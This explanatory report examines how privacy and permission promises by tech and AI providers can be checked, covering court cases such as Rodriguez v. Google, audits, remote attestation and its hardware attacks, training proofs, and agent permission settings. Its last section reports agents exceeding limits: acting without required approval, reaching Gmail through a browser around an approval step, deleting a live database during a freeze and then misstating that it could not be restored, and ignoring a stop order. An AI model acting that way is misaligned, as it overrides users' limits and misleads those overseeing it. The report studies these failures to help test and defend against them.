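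A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can sue. California's privacy torts are hard to prove because courts don't usually consider routine commercial behavior "highly offensive". Courts weigh how sensitive the data was, how the company obtained it and why.

California's opt-out rules let people stop a business from selling their personal information or sharing it for targeted advertising, but they don't give a general right to stop a chatbot company from training its own models on chats. A company that offers a training opt-out and ignores it is more likely to face a deception claim than a claim under these rules. The rules fit third-party trackers better, and state law counts device identifiers and IP addresses as personal information.

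EU law is the most useful route when the evidence is on a company's servers. The company has to be able to show that it complied and, if it relies on consent, that the user consented. A person who complains to a regulator doesn't need to prove what happened inside the company. But the right to erasure has exceptions, including one for data the company needs for a lawsuit.

### The switch in Rodriguez v. Google

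In July 2020, Anibal Rodriguez and other users sued Google over a setting called Web & App Activity. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described the setting in its *Order Denying Google's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). On its account page, Google invited users to "choose which settings will save data in your Google Account". A main switch covered activity on Google's own sites and apps. A second switch, which worked only if the first was on, added Chrome history and activity from "sites, apps, and devices that use Google services".

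Many apps from other companies contain Google Analytics for Firebase, a free tool that shows developers how people use their apps. The plaintiffs' expert said it was in 60% of the top apps. The tool sent Google a record of the user's interactions with ads, along with device identifiers, whether the switch was on or off. If someone tapped an ad and later bought something in the advertiser's app, Google could connect the two.

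Google didn't deny collecting this data but argued that it was pseudonymous, stored under a device identifier rather than the person's account. Google said it kept the two sets of records separate, encrypted any overlapping data and deleted the key after six days, and prohibited employees from joining the records.

Google also argued that it had told users about the collection. It said the phrase "in your Google Account" showed that the switch controlled only whether Google linked activity to the account. Users who turned the switch off also saw an "Are You Sure?" screen that linked to information about what Google would still collect.

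In January 2025, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to decide the case without a trial. Nothing near the switch clearly explained that turning it off would only detach the data from the account. Google's privacy policy distinguished personal from non-personal information, but didn't mention the switch there. Google had won an earlier case, Hammerling, because its policy expressly disclosed that it tracked activity in other companies' apps. In this case, though, the wording of the switch could lead a reasonable user to expect the opposite of the general policy. A chatbot company that puts an exception on a separate help page could face the same argument.

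Seeborg was less convinced that the collection was highly offensive. He found no evidence that Google had used the data to build detailed marketing profiles, and he noted its efforts to keep the records separate. He let the claim proceed largely because internal messages suggested that Google knew its wording was unclear. One employee wrote that teams shouldn't use any data when the switch was off, because that was what most users expected. Other messages described Google as "intentionally vague" because the truth "could sound alarming to users". Google replied that these were ordinary suggestions for improvement, some from people who didn't know the setting well.

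### The verdict

The jury heard three weeks of evidence, including a survey commissioned by Google in which participants expected the switch to stop Google from saving their activity (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for Equitable Relief and Denying Motion to Decertify*, 2026). In one email, a Google employee called the wording "very deceptive".

On 3 September 2025, the jury found Google liable for intrusion upon seclusion and for invasion of privacy under California's constitution. It rejected Google's defense that users had consented and awarded $425,651,947 to a class of about 98 million people, or roughly $4.34 each. The plaintiffs had asked for $31 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial* (2025) quotes the foreperson, Michael Bowman, who said the jurors had tried to think like an average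 user, who is "probably a skimmer".

Google won on the third claim, under a California computer-crime law. The plaintiffs had to prove that Google had knowingly accessed their devices and taken or used data without permission, and that they had suffered damage or loss. It is unclear which part the jury found unproven. The jury also declined to award punitive damages.

A recording of network traffic would have added little to this case, because Google admitted collecting the data. The dispute was about what the switch meant, and an outsider could have produced some of the most useful evidence on that question. A comprehension test like the one for ChatGPT's training switch measures much the same thing as Google's own survey. But the emails came out only because the lawsuit forced Google to hand them over.

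### After the verdict

The plaintiffs then asked Seeborg to make Google give up $2.36 billion in profits. He refused on 30 January 2026, partly because damages were already an adequate remedy and partly because he didn't accept the estimate.

The plaintiffs' expert started with Google's US revenue from three advertising products and narrowed it to users who had the switch off. He then multiplied that amount by the share Google attributed to conversions, which are purchases or other actions that follow an advertisement. But that share didn't measure what Google earned from the data. If an advertiser spends $100 and $55 of it leads to app downloads, Google attributes 55% to conversions, even though the advertiser spent the money before Google measured anything. Seeborg wrote that the plaintiffs needed to compare what advertisers spent with what they would have spent without the data. A Google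 witness testified that about 80% of advertisers also used another company's measurement service.

Seeborg also refused to order Google to stop the collection, delete the data, destroy models and algorithms built with it, or accept an outside monitor. He reasoned that the collection was illegal only because Google had misdescribed it, and that Google had since corrected the description. The top of the settings page now reads "regardless of these settings, Google can collect and use data" not associated with the account. The plaintiffs considered this too vague. Reuters' *Google defeats bid for billions of dollars of new penalties in* (2026) reports that they had accused Google of leaving its disclosures unchanged.

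This reasoning could affect AI products such as Google's Gemini, whose privacy notice has a similar exception for anonymized chats. But a privacy notice is less prominent than a sentence at the top of a settings page, so the ruling doesn't establish that the notice would be enough.

On the same day, Seeborg also denied Google's request to break up the class, which would have canceled the verdict. Google argued that users had different apps and therefore lost different data, but Seeborg answered that they had all received the same promise.

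The final judgment, covering July 2016 to September 2024, gave about $247 million to Android users and $178 million to others (MLex, *US judge finalizes $425.6m jury verdict against Google*, 2026). In August 2026, Judge Seeborg rejected Google's attempt to overturn the verdict and the plaintiffs' request for a new trial (MLex, *Google, plaintiffs denied judgment, new trial in US app-tracking case*, 2026). Google had cited an appeal ruling that cleared Microsoft over similar analytics. Seeborg replied that nobody had accused Microsoft of misleading anyone (Drecksler, *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict*, 2026).

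Google filed a notice of appeal on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, could still reverse the verdict.

### Other recent cases

Few of the 2025 and 2026 cases were about a setting in an AI product. Most concerned ordinary apps and browsers, or how AI companies collected data.

The largest European case against a chatbot company failed over jurisdiction. In that case, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and for failing to inform users properly. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes the fine as the first over generative AI under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law.

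On 18 March 2026, a Rome court annulled the €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had imposed on OpenAI. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European office leads cross-border cases. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that Ireland's regulator had taken on that role for OpenAI in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision. The court therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law, and the Irish regulator could still take up the question. In May 2026, Canadian regulators found that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent.

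In March 2026, the FTC settled with the dating app OkCupid and its affiliate Match over allegations that OkCupid had broken a privacy promise by giving an outside company the personal data of millions of users. Inside Privacy's *FTC Alleges OkCupid Data Sharing Amounted to a Deceptive Practice* identifies the company as Clarifai, in which an OkCupid founder had invested. According to PPC Land's *OkCupid gave nearly 3 million user photos to a facial recognition startup*, the complaint alleges efforts since September 2014 to conceal the sharing. When users asked about its connection to Clarifai, OkCupid allegedly told them that any suggestion it had released their information was false.

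The Chrome sync case resembles Rodriguez. Users alleged that Chrome sent Google personal information even when they chose not to sync the browser with their accounts. An appeals court revived the case in 2024, ruling that the trial judge should have asked what a reasonable user would understand from Google's disclosures. The judge later refused to let the users sue as a class. Law360's *Google Can't Ditch Most Chrome Privacy Claims* reports that most of the claims then survived as individual claims.

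| Case | Promise | Alleged or proven behavior | Main proof | Outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Web & App Activity | Users choose what activity Google saves | Collected app data with the switch off | Google's admission, its emails and its survey | $425.7 million | Jury verdict, under appeal |
| Google, Chrome sync | No collection of certain data without syncing | Allegedly collected it anyway | Google's disclosures; it didn't dispute the collection | None yet | Individual claims continuing |
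| Google Assistant | Records only after its wake word | Allegedly recorded without it | Never tested at trial | $68 million | Settled without admission |
| OkCupid and Match | No sharing outside the privacy policy | Allegedly gave photos and locations to Clarifai | FTC investigation | Ban on misrepresenting privacy practices | Settled |
| Cox Media Group and two other firms | Consumers had opted in to "Active Listening" | Allegedly had no such consent and used no voice data | FTC investigation | $930,000 | Settled without admitting or denying |
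| OpenAI, Italy | No particular setting | Allegedly trained without a legal basis or clear notice | Garante's investigation | €15 million fine | Annulled over jurisdiction |
| OpenAI, Canada | No particular setting | Collected data without valid consent | Regulators' investigation | Adverse finding | Found by regulators |

### Comparing the remedies

Even large awards and settlements can leave each user with little or no money. California Attorney's Fees reports that Judge Seeborg awarded the lawyers in Rodriguez about $146.8 million, which would leave a little under $3 for each class member. In a separate case over location data, Google is to pay $62 million to lawyers and outside organizations and nothing to individual users. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts* reports that the appeals court accepted this because paying everyone would be "infeasible".

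Companies may also pay much less than the announced fine, or pay much later. The advocacy group noyb said in September 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of its regulator's fines against major companies, according to PPC Land. Billions of euros in fines were still under appeal, so the share could rise. In the US, the FTC suspended a $500,000 penalty against Apitor, which couldn't afford it, according to Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*. Apitor still had to limit how long it kept data and delete children's information on request.

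When Google settled a lawsuit over Chrome's Incognito mode in 2024, it agreed to destroy billions of records but paid users nothing. *Google must face mobile phone privacy class action, possible trial* (Stempel, 2025) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers, who had an interest in a high figure, valued the deal at more than $5 billion. Deletion protects people from future uses of their data, which a $3 payment doesn't, but someone has to check that it happened, since Amazon, for example, repeatedly failed to delete Alexa users' location data.

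The FTC's settlement with Everalbum required the company to destroy models. The plaintiffs in Rodriguez asked for the same remedy after winning at trial, but Judge Seeborg denied it because he considered the damages to be payment for Google's future use of the data as well. On that reasoning, a company could pay once for breaking a training opt-out and keep the model.

**Court orders and outside assessors.** An order not to mislead users, like the one against OkCupid, places almost no burden on an honest company, but it lets a court punish a company that breaks it. An outside assessor can look for violations that users would never see, but Seeborg saw no need for a monitor because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Google was acting in bad faith. Regulators can also withdraw an order. Krawiec reports in *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* that in December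 2025 the FTC set aside its final order against the AI company Rytr, in a case that wasn't about privacy.

For someone worried that a training opt-out didn't work, the most useful remedy would be deletion of the chats and any model trained on them, with an assessor to confirm both deletions. Money is easier to obtain because a court can set the amount without understanding the company's systems.

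### Whether enforcement deters

Google's record looks like evidence that enforcement doesn't work. Google settled the Incognito case in 2024 and lost Rodriguez in 2025. *Someone is Always Watching* (Staab, 2025) notes that Google had agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion over alleged consumer-protection violations four months before that verdict. Google then settled the Assistant case in 2026.

But much of the conduct in these cases happened at the same time. The period covered by Rodriguez began in 2016, and users sued over Assistant in 2019. A company that breaks several promises and later pays for each hasn't necessarily ignored a penalty. To show that it has, a case would have to concern conduct that began, or continued unchanged, after the company had paid for something similar.

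The Web & App Activity switch partly meets that test. Users had been suing over it since 2020, and the same law firms had also obtained the Incognito settlement. Google still didn't correct the wording until after the trial, and it didn't change what it collects. The verdict therefore seems to have produced a more accurate label, but users who turn the switch off get no more privacy than before.

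The size of the award may explain why the threat of a lawsuit wasn't enough. Suppose a company earns $400 million by ignoring a setting and would have to pay $425 million if it lost in court. Leaving aside legal fees and damage to its reputation, ignoring the setting is profitable unless the company thinks it has at least a 94% chance of losing. Google's actual profit in Rodriguez is disputed. Seeborg inferred from the verdict that the jury put it at no more than $425 million, while the plaintiffs put it at more than five times that.

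The chance of paying is usually far below 94%. Only 1.3% of GDPR cases led to a fine between 2018 and 2023, according to European Data Protection Board figures cited by PPC Land, though many of those cases may have been minor or unfounded. Private lawsuits can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the setting. Mayer Brown (2026), which represents Google, reports that a judge refused to let Safari users sue as a class in a tracking-cookie case that began in 2012. Google says it placed those cookies unintentionally because of how browser makers had programmed their software.

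Court records also leave out companies that enforcement deterred, such as one that fixes a misleading switch because its lawyers have read about Rodriguez. An investigation can lead a company to change a product well before any penalty, as Amazon's changes to Alexa during the FTC's inquiry suggest. To measure this wider effect, researchers could test the same settings at many companies before and after a major ruling, including companies that weren't involved in it.

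## Independent verification from inside the provider

The commonest evidence that somebody has looked inside a provider's systems is an audit report.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

Business customers often ask a provider for a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm's opinion on how the provider protects the data it handles. The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The provider pays the firm, decides which part of its business the firm will examine, and chooses which areas to include besides security. It also lists the procedures, called controls, that it wants examined. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often a year.

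A SOC 3 report is a shorter version of a SOC 2 report for general readers. Apple has one for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. EY (2026) concluded that Apple's controls were effective from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. But EY examined only the "provisioning system", the procedures Apple uses to check its servers and issue certificates to them. Apple chose security, processing integrity and confidentiality as the criteria, and left out privacy. EY did not examine the three companies that provide physical security at some data centers, the integrity of Apple's AI services, or requests that go to ChatGPT. Members of the public may read the report only if they agree not to rely on it.

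The report is still useful because a user's phone trusts these servers based on their certificates. But the report doesn't show whether Apple keeps users' questions.

An auditor can also confirm that a control exists without testing its effect. Suppose the control is a deletion program that runs every night. The auditor picks 25 nights, finds a log entry for each and reports no exceptions, even though the program skips a database that nobody added to its list. To test the effect, the auditor would have to delete a known chat and search for it.

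Reviewers often have to mix the two. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group reviewed Google's equivalent of Apple's system, at Google's request. To find out whether a crash could save a copy of users' data, the reviewers read the configuration files, then tested the effect by watching over a screen share as Google crashed three programs. No copy of the programs' memory appeared. But Google's crash tool still showed their error messages, and the reviewers had to accept Google's word that it strips user data from them.

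### Assessments that regulators ordered

US regulators have relied on audits for years. An FTC privacy order typically lasts 20 years and requires regular independent assessments, according to IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*.

A 2012 Federal Trade Commission order required Facebook to get an independent privacy assessment every two years. The accounting firm PwC wrote in its 2017 assessment that "Facebook's privacy controls were operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy. By then the political data firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested the personal data of 87 million users. Ortutay (2018) reports in *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks* that Facebook knew about the misuse during the period PwC assessed, February 2015 to February 2017. The redactions make it hard to tell whether PwC tested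 how Facebook's sharing settings behaved or mainly reviewed Facebook's descriptions of them.

Critics blamed the terms of the assessments. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) describes complaints that the FTC let companies such as Facebook and Google choose how outsiders would oversee them. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that PwC's 2019 assessment did find fault, for example with Facebook's privacy training for employees, but by then the scandal had been public for a year.

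In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had repeatedly used deceptive disclosures and settings to undermine users' privacy preferences, which let apps collect information about their users' friends (FTC, 2019). Under the new order, the privacy assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely mainly on what Facebook's managers assert. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor.

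A later assessment found gaps and weaknesses, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. The stricter terms may not be the only reason it found them, since Facebook was under closer scrutiny by then, but they are still the terms to look for. In an audit report, "inquiry" means the auditor asked staff, "inspection" means the auditor read records, and "re-performance" means the auditor repeated the procedure. If the auditor checked a retention promise only by inquiry, the finding is little better than the company's own statement.

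### How remote attestation works

An audit covers a past period, and the company can change its software the next day. Remote attestation lets a user's device check the software each time it connects. For the question about the numb hand, it would work like this:

1. When the server starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software, called the measurement, before running it.
2. The hardware signs the measurement with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The signed report also includes an encryption key that only this server can use.
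3. The phone checks the signature, then looks for the measurement in a public log. The company can add entries to the log but can't remove or alter one without detection.
4. If the measurement is in the log, the phone encrypts the question with the server's key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The phone should also send a random number for the hardware to include in the signed report. Without one, an attacker could reuse an old report.

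An expert still has to read the logged software to find out whether it saves questions. If it doesn't, and the hardware is sound, every phone that completes these steps is connected to software that doesn't save questions.

### Apple, Google and WhatsApp

In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to use a request only to answer it, to keep nothing afterward and to give its own staff no access. Researchers can check much of this in the software. The servers have no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging. The key that encrypts a server's storage changes at every restart, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

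Apple promises to publish each production version within 90 days of adding it to the log. A phone may therefore send data to software that no outsider has yet been able to read, although Apple couldn't later deny having run it. Apple publishes the source code for only some security-critical parts, so researchers have to work out the rest from the finished programs, which is slower.

Trail of Bits, a security company, objected in *PCC* (2024) that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what the check can prove to someone who distrusts Apple. Apple answered part of this objection in June 2026, when it extended the system to Google's data centers. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component there that could leak user data needs attestation rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla add in *Powering the next era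 of Confidential AI* (2026) that outsiders can inspect the open-source software on the host machines. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer, so a tester would need to check which were active during a test.

Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. In the version released in November 2025, the phone checked that the server could use a particular key, which Google's internal systems released only to servers whose measurement they had approved. The phone itself did not look up the measurement. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that the company published hashes of the programs. A hash can reveal that a program has changed, but not what it does. The document also says that Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later.

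NCC Group spent 100 person-days on the system and reported 11 findings, none rated above medium. Anderson and colleagues concluded that it protects users well against a rogue employee but not against Google as an organization. They considered this unavoidable because Google builds the chips, and the chips must process the data unencrypted. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist but are far too slow for AI models. The reviewers also noted that only Google, and auditors it admits, could verify whether anyone had compromised the system.

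Meta's Private Processing handles WhatsApp tasks such as summarizing unread messages. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), AMD and Nvidia make the chips, Cloudflare keeps the log, and Fastly provides the encryption keys for a relay that hides the user's IP address from Meta.

Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues spent 115 person-days checking seven promises for Meta (*Security and Privacy Assessment*, 2025). They confirmed from the source code that only the user can start a summary and that the system keeps no messages afterward. The system did not fully meet the promise that independent researchers can verify everything, because some components are not open source. Users still have to trust Meta not to hide malicious behavior in those components and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly.

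| System | What the user's device checks | What outsiders can check | What outsiders can't inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | The measurement, against Apple's public log | Whether published software stores requests or lets staff in | Apple's chip production, and the newest software for up to 90 days |
| Google Private AI Compute (November 2025) | A key that Google's own systems control | Which program hashes Google has published | The programs and the attestation evidence, without Google's permission |
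| WhatsApp Private Processing | The measurement, against Cloudflare's log | Whether the server runs logged software | The source code of closed components |

### When attestation passes and protection fails

A second review of WhatsApp's system found cases where the phone's check would have passed while an attacker read the messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them serious.

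One flaw was that the server loaded configuration files after the hardware had taken its measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used such a file to load code that copied every message to another server, without changing the measurement. Another flaw was the missing random number. Someone who broke into one server once could have saved its report and keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and received messages from every phone that connected to it.

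Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly before launch. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why. This is good for WhatsApp's users, but Trail of Bits expects other companies to make the same mistakes. A company's claim that its product "uses attestation" is therefore weak evidence until someone has tried to defeat the attestation.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

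Attestation depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that an attacker could break this protection on recent server hardware. The attack uses a small, cheap device, placed between a memory module and its slot, to watch data pass between the memory and the processor. Two attacks from the previous month, Battering RAM and WireTap, had worked only on an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail affected the latest protections from Intel and AMD and broke attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. With a stolen signing key, an attacker can produce a valid attestation report for software that isn't running under protection.

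According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack requires both physical access to the machine and control of the core of its operating system. It is usually called impractical because most hackers don't have both. But the provider does, and the provider's promise is what the user wants to check.

Better replies rely on safeguards elsewhere in the system. A company can publish a list of the machines that belong to its service, so that a key stolen from a machine elsewhere is useless. Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that hardware attacks on WhatsApp's system would be infeasible only if the public logs included machine identifiers. Apple keeps a ledger of the Google Cloud hardware it uses.

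Relays also help by hiding who sent each request, so an attacker can't direct a chosen person's question to a compromised server. Suppose a phone encrypts each question so that only 5 of 1,000 servers can read it. One compromised server could then read about 0.5% of questions, but the attacker couldn't choose which ones.

None of this stops a provider willing to compromise its whole fleet. Attestation on this hardware is good evidence against tampering by a lone employee or a thief, but weaker evidence against tampering by a determined provider, which would have to involve many people and keep them quiet. The researchers didn't attack Apple's own chips, but Apple's expansion into Google's data centers relies partly on Intel and Nvidia hardware, so its requirement for two independent vendors is important.

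### Logged software that nobody reads

A public log doesn't help much if no one examines the programs in it. Apple tries to encourage researchers to examine them by offering rewards, analysis tools and a version of its server software that runs on a Mac. But the work is slow. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 12 weeks of effort for one review, even with Meta's cooperation.

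Two teams examined WhatsApp's system in 2025, and the three findings that Bakos Lang and colleagues highlighted were different from the four that Trail of Bits later described. The code was changing during that time, which may explain some of the difference. The mismatch still suggests that careful reviewers can miss problems, so one clean review is not enough. Every update also adds new code to review.

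The log has some value even when nobody is reading it. To spy on one user by giving them an altered program, a provider would have to log that program where anyone could find it, then or years later. Outsiders can make full use of this evidence only if they can compile the published source code and get exactly the same program, with the same hash. Trail of Bits reports that WhatsApp's system hasn't fully achieved this.

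### Data that leave the protected system

Attestation covers a message only while it is inside the attested machines. If Siri passes a question to ChatGPT, Apple's guarantees no longer apply. WhatsApp's system can now search the web, which means sending whoever runs the search engine a query based on the user's request. Apple uses its new servers in Google's data centers for AI that operates other tools, and those tools may keep what they receive. Somebody has to check separately whether an agent obeys its permissions as it acts.

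The phone is outside the attested system too. Trail of Bits found that the WhatsApp app could log sensitive data on the user's device, and rated the risk low. NCC Group's review of Google's system excluded the phone apps.

Attestation also can't show that a company deleted copies made earlier. If a provider moved to attested servers today, the check wouldn't cover last year's chats in an old database, a backup or a contractor's files. Anyone checking those would still have to rely on the provider's deletion records. Attestation suits a promise never to store something better than a promise to erase it after 30 days, because an expert can look for code that saves a question, but nobody can inspect every place a saved question might have gone.

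### Proving what a model learned from

For training, a company could in principle prove what data it used without showing the data to anyone. It first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of a data set without revealing them, and does the same for the finished model. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. If D is the data set and M the model, the statement is:

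M = Train(D)

*ZKBoost* (2026) applies the idea to a model built from decision trees and sets out what such a proof guarantees. An honest company can always produce a valid proof, and no company can produce one without a data set that yields the committed model under the stated training procedure. The checker learns nothing about the data set or the model beyond the commitments. *ZKPROV* (2025) pursues a similar goal for language models by proving which data set a model was trained on.

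To confirm a training opt-out, the company would also have to prove that D contains no opted-out chats. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that could help. After the company has committed to its data, an auditor can request the result of any calculation on that data, along with a proof that the result is correct. The auditor could ask how many records match a list of opted-out chats. Finally, the company would have to prove that the model answering users is M and not another model it trained separately.

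The difficulty with a full proof is its cost, because it covers every step of training, including the model's predictions, the calculation of its errors and the update to its weights. A trillion tokens, split into sequences of 512, make about 2 billion sequences. If proving each took one second, an invented and probably optimistic figure, the proof would need about 62 years of computing. A company could spread that over many machines, but it would have to pay for them on top of the training.

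*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes two approaches that need less computation. One is to prove only a fine-tuning stage that changes a small set of added weights. This could cover chats used at that stage but not anything the original model had already learned. The other is to prove that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. The computation this needs doesn't grow with the number of training steps, but the proof can't confirm an opt-out because a score doesn't show which chats the model learned from.

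*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reaches the largest scale in this work, 13 billion parameters, or weights. The researchers timed individual operations on artificial data, one 512-token sequence at a time, and added up the times for 14 model designs. The result is an estimate of the time needed at that size, since they didn't prove the full training of a real 13-billion-parameter model. Of the earlier proofs of training they considered for comparison, only one had public code, and that code was for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model.

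Even a proof that took little computation would cover only the data the company declared. If the company used an AI model to rewrite opted-out chats as practice questions and trained on those, searching the training data for the original chats would find nothing. The auditor would need to trace where each part of the data set came from.

### Inspection with live test accounts

A regulator can combine an outsider's test accounts with an insider's access. The inspector opens ordinary accounts, some with the setting on and some with it off, without telling the company which they are, since it could give them special treatment. The inspector plants canaries in all of them, deletes some of the chats and waits for the company's stated periods to pass.

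The inspector then uses the regulator's legal powers to require a search of the provider's systems for the canaries, and watches the search. It should cover databases, backups, human reviewers' queues, contractors' files and training data, and look for the canaries' text rather than the accounts they came from. Canaries from accounts that allow training serve as the control, because the search should find them in the training data.

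An inspector inside the provider can test a training opt-out by searching the training files for test chats. This is far more sensitive than questioning the finished model, as an outside canary test does, because a chat that barely changed the model's weights is still easy to find in a file. The inspector can also check who opened each test chat, which is the only practical way to test an opt-out from human review.

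The inspector can search only the systems that someone has disclosed or discovered, and a repeat inspection needs new accounts and canaries. But the method needs no new technology, and Facebook's 2019 order already requires an assessor to do independent sampling and testing. A regulator could require live test accounts in the next such order.

### The cheapest evidence for each promise

One clear failure disproves any of the promises below, but confirming them takes more work. The table gives the most easily obtained evidence that would confirm them reasonably well.

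| Promise | Cheapest evidence that would confirm it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retention: the provider erases deleted chats on schedule | An inspector's search for deleted test chats in live systems and backups | Systems that nobody disclosed |
| Retention: the provider keeps nothing after answering | Attestation, with an expert review of the logged software | Hardware attacks and data sent elsewhere |
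| Memory: the assistant stops using a deleted memory | Questions in new chats after the stated delay, with control accounts | Whether the provider still stores it |
| Listening: the mute button turns off the microphones | A voltage measurement on an opened device, with a check of what controls the power | Other models of the device |
| Tracking: no outside company receives private chats | Repeated browser recordings, with an inspection of what the provider's servers send | Trackers added later |
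| Training: the provider doesn't train on opted-out chats | An inspector's search of the training data for canaries from both groups of accounts | Text that the provider rewrote from chats |

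## Permission settings on AI agents

An agent's permissions are in some ways easier to test than data retention or training settings, because a sent email or a deleted file leaves a record that the user can check. But one product can block a forbidden action outright while another only instructs the model not to take it, and the two may look identical on the settings page.

### What a permission promises

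A complete permission would state which data, actions and approvals it covers and when it ends, but most settings pages state less. When Michael and Roesner (2026) examined Claude's chatbot in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, it offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked", none of which explains what counts as approval.

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the user wanted. For example, an agent allowed to read a whole inbox can open a lawyer's messages while looking for a doctor's letter. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about coding agents. They recommend that permission systems separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. A tester should make the same distinction, because only a forbidden action shows that the setting failed.

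### Three places to enforce a limit

Suppose someone asks an agent to find a neurologist's letter in their inbox and draft a reply, but not to send anything.

The simplest way to enforce a permission setting is to add an instruction such as "Don't send emails without asking" to the text the model reads, along with the user's request and the emails themselves. Whether the limit holds depends on how the model interprets all that text. It might treat "sort this out with the clinic" as permission to send. It might also mistake wording in a stranger's email for an instruction from the user, which prompt injection attacks exploit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when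 she told it to.

A second option is to put a check in the software around the model. To send an email, a model writes a request to use an email tool, and ordinary software carries out the request. That software can hold every such request until the user approves it, however the model has interpreted its instructions. But the check has to recognize every tool that can send something, including a calendar tool that emails invitations to guests. Yan built a program that used a language model to sort tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. In a simulation that banned one kind of action at a time, the program let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Passing uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%.

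Some products use a second model to decide which requests need approval. The second model adds protection if the first makes a mistake, but the limit still depends on a model's interpretation.

The third option is to limit the credentials and files the agent holds. If the user gives it a read-only key to the mailbox, the mail server will reject any attempt to send, whatever the model outputs. The agent can still write the reply for the user to copy into an email. This option is the most reliable of the three, but it only blocks sending with that key. An agent that also controls a browser logged in to the same mailbox could press "Send" in the browser, and even a read-only agent could reveal the letter's contents by typing them into a web search.

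Michael and Roesner tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June 2026. Some settings worked as described. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval before every action that needed permission. In Codex, automatic review by a model was off by default and had a visible switch.

Claude's "Needs approval" setting was less reliable. Claude created an email draft without asking while this setting was selected, and a record in the browser showed that the software had marked approval as not required. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A draft does little harm, but a user who had chosen "Needs approval" would expect to be asked. Users could prevent this behavior only by blocking the tool completely.

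ChatGPT's agent mode could get around the approval required for Gmail access elsewhere in ChatGPT. It opened Gmail freely in a remote browser, for which the researchers found no permission settings.

These were walkthroughs, so they don't give failure rates. The products change often, and Claude's behavior may already be different. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check was due to become the default in most Claude apps on several plans in late October. The change would at least make it clear to users that a model is approving actions for them.

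### Stated limits that did not hold

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze", during which nothing was supposed to change, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. It then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

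Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the model. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's site, Replit's apps had used one database for both testing and live data, so the agent needed access to the live data to do its normal work. The agent's explanation, that it had panicked and ignored its orders, is poor evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

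Replit responded by restricting the agent's access instead of relying on instructions. Its documentation now describes separate development and production databases. Replit says that the agent can't modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. The agent can still change it indirectly, because a table deleted from the development database is also deleted from the production database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the protection then depends on the user reading the prompt.

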